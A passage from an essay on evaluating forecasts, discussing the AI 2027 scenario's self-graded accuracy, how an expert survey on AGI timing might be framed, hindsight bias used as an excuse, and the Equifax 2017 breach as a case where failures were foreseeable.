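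The group published its predictions with dates, so nobody could later claim that it had expected slower progress. But the record doesn't show how to combine results on very different measures into one figure, or whether 65% is good. A forecast of half the predicted pace would have been more accurate than the group's, though a forecast of almost no progress would have been less accurate. The group also graded itself, as O'Hanlon did, so outsiders should check its choices. Because it had written a scenario, which describes one possible path in detail, the group could fairly say that it never expected every detail to come true, but it should then say how likely it thought each one was.

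We can soon test AI 2027 on a prediction closer to the offense-defense balance. According to Murphy and Stone, it predicts widespread autonomous cyberattacks by February 2027. "Widespread" still needs a definition, and it would be better to agree on one before that date.

A survey can avoid some of these problems by asking for probabilities. For example, researchers could define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms most professionals in every desk job, then ask a panel of experts how likely it is that most of the panel will agree by 2050 that AGI exists. The median answer might be 60%.

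Unlike Panetta's warning, that forecast would have a deadline, a probability and a rule for deciding the result. But the panel would still have to decide whether a particular system met the definition, and people could dispute its decision. Even a perfect forecast of when AGI will arrive wouldn't show whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

### Hindsight bias as an excuse

People who know about hindsight bias can use it to excuse almost any forecast. If February 2027 passes without widespread autonomous attacks, someone who was sure they were coming could say the forecast looks foolish only in hindsight. If a destructive attack does come, someone who told the public not to worry could say nobody could have known. Either might be right, but both have to show what evidence they had at the time and how confident they claimed to be.

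A fairer verdict on the old alarms is also not evidence for the new ones. Baldwin's critics may have been unfair to him, but that doesn't make an AI catastrophe more likely. And if the cost of attacking has fallen since Gorelick warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor, the fact that her listeners didn't see one doesn't make one less likely now.

Fair criticism of a past failure may need little hindsight, as in the case of the American credit bureau Equifax. In 2017 hackers stole records on about 148 million Americans through a flaw in the company's systems. A fix had been available for two months when the attack began, and Equifax took another 76 days to notice the attack. According to Murphy and Stone, Equifax's own audit had found eight deficiencies in how it installed updates years earlier, and the company hadn't carried out the audit's recommendations. Its managers therefore had a written list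 of what to fix before the attack, even though they couldn't have known who would attack or when.
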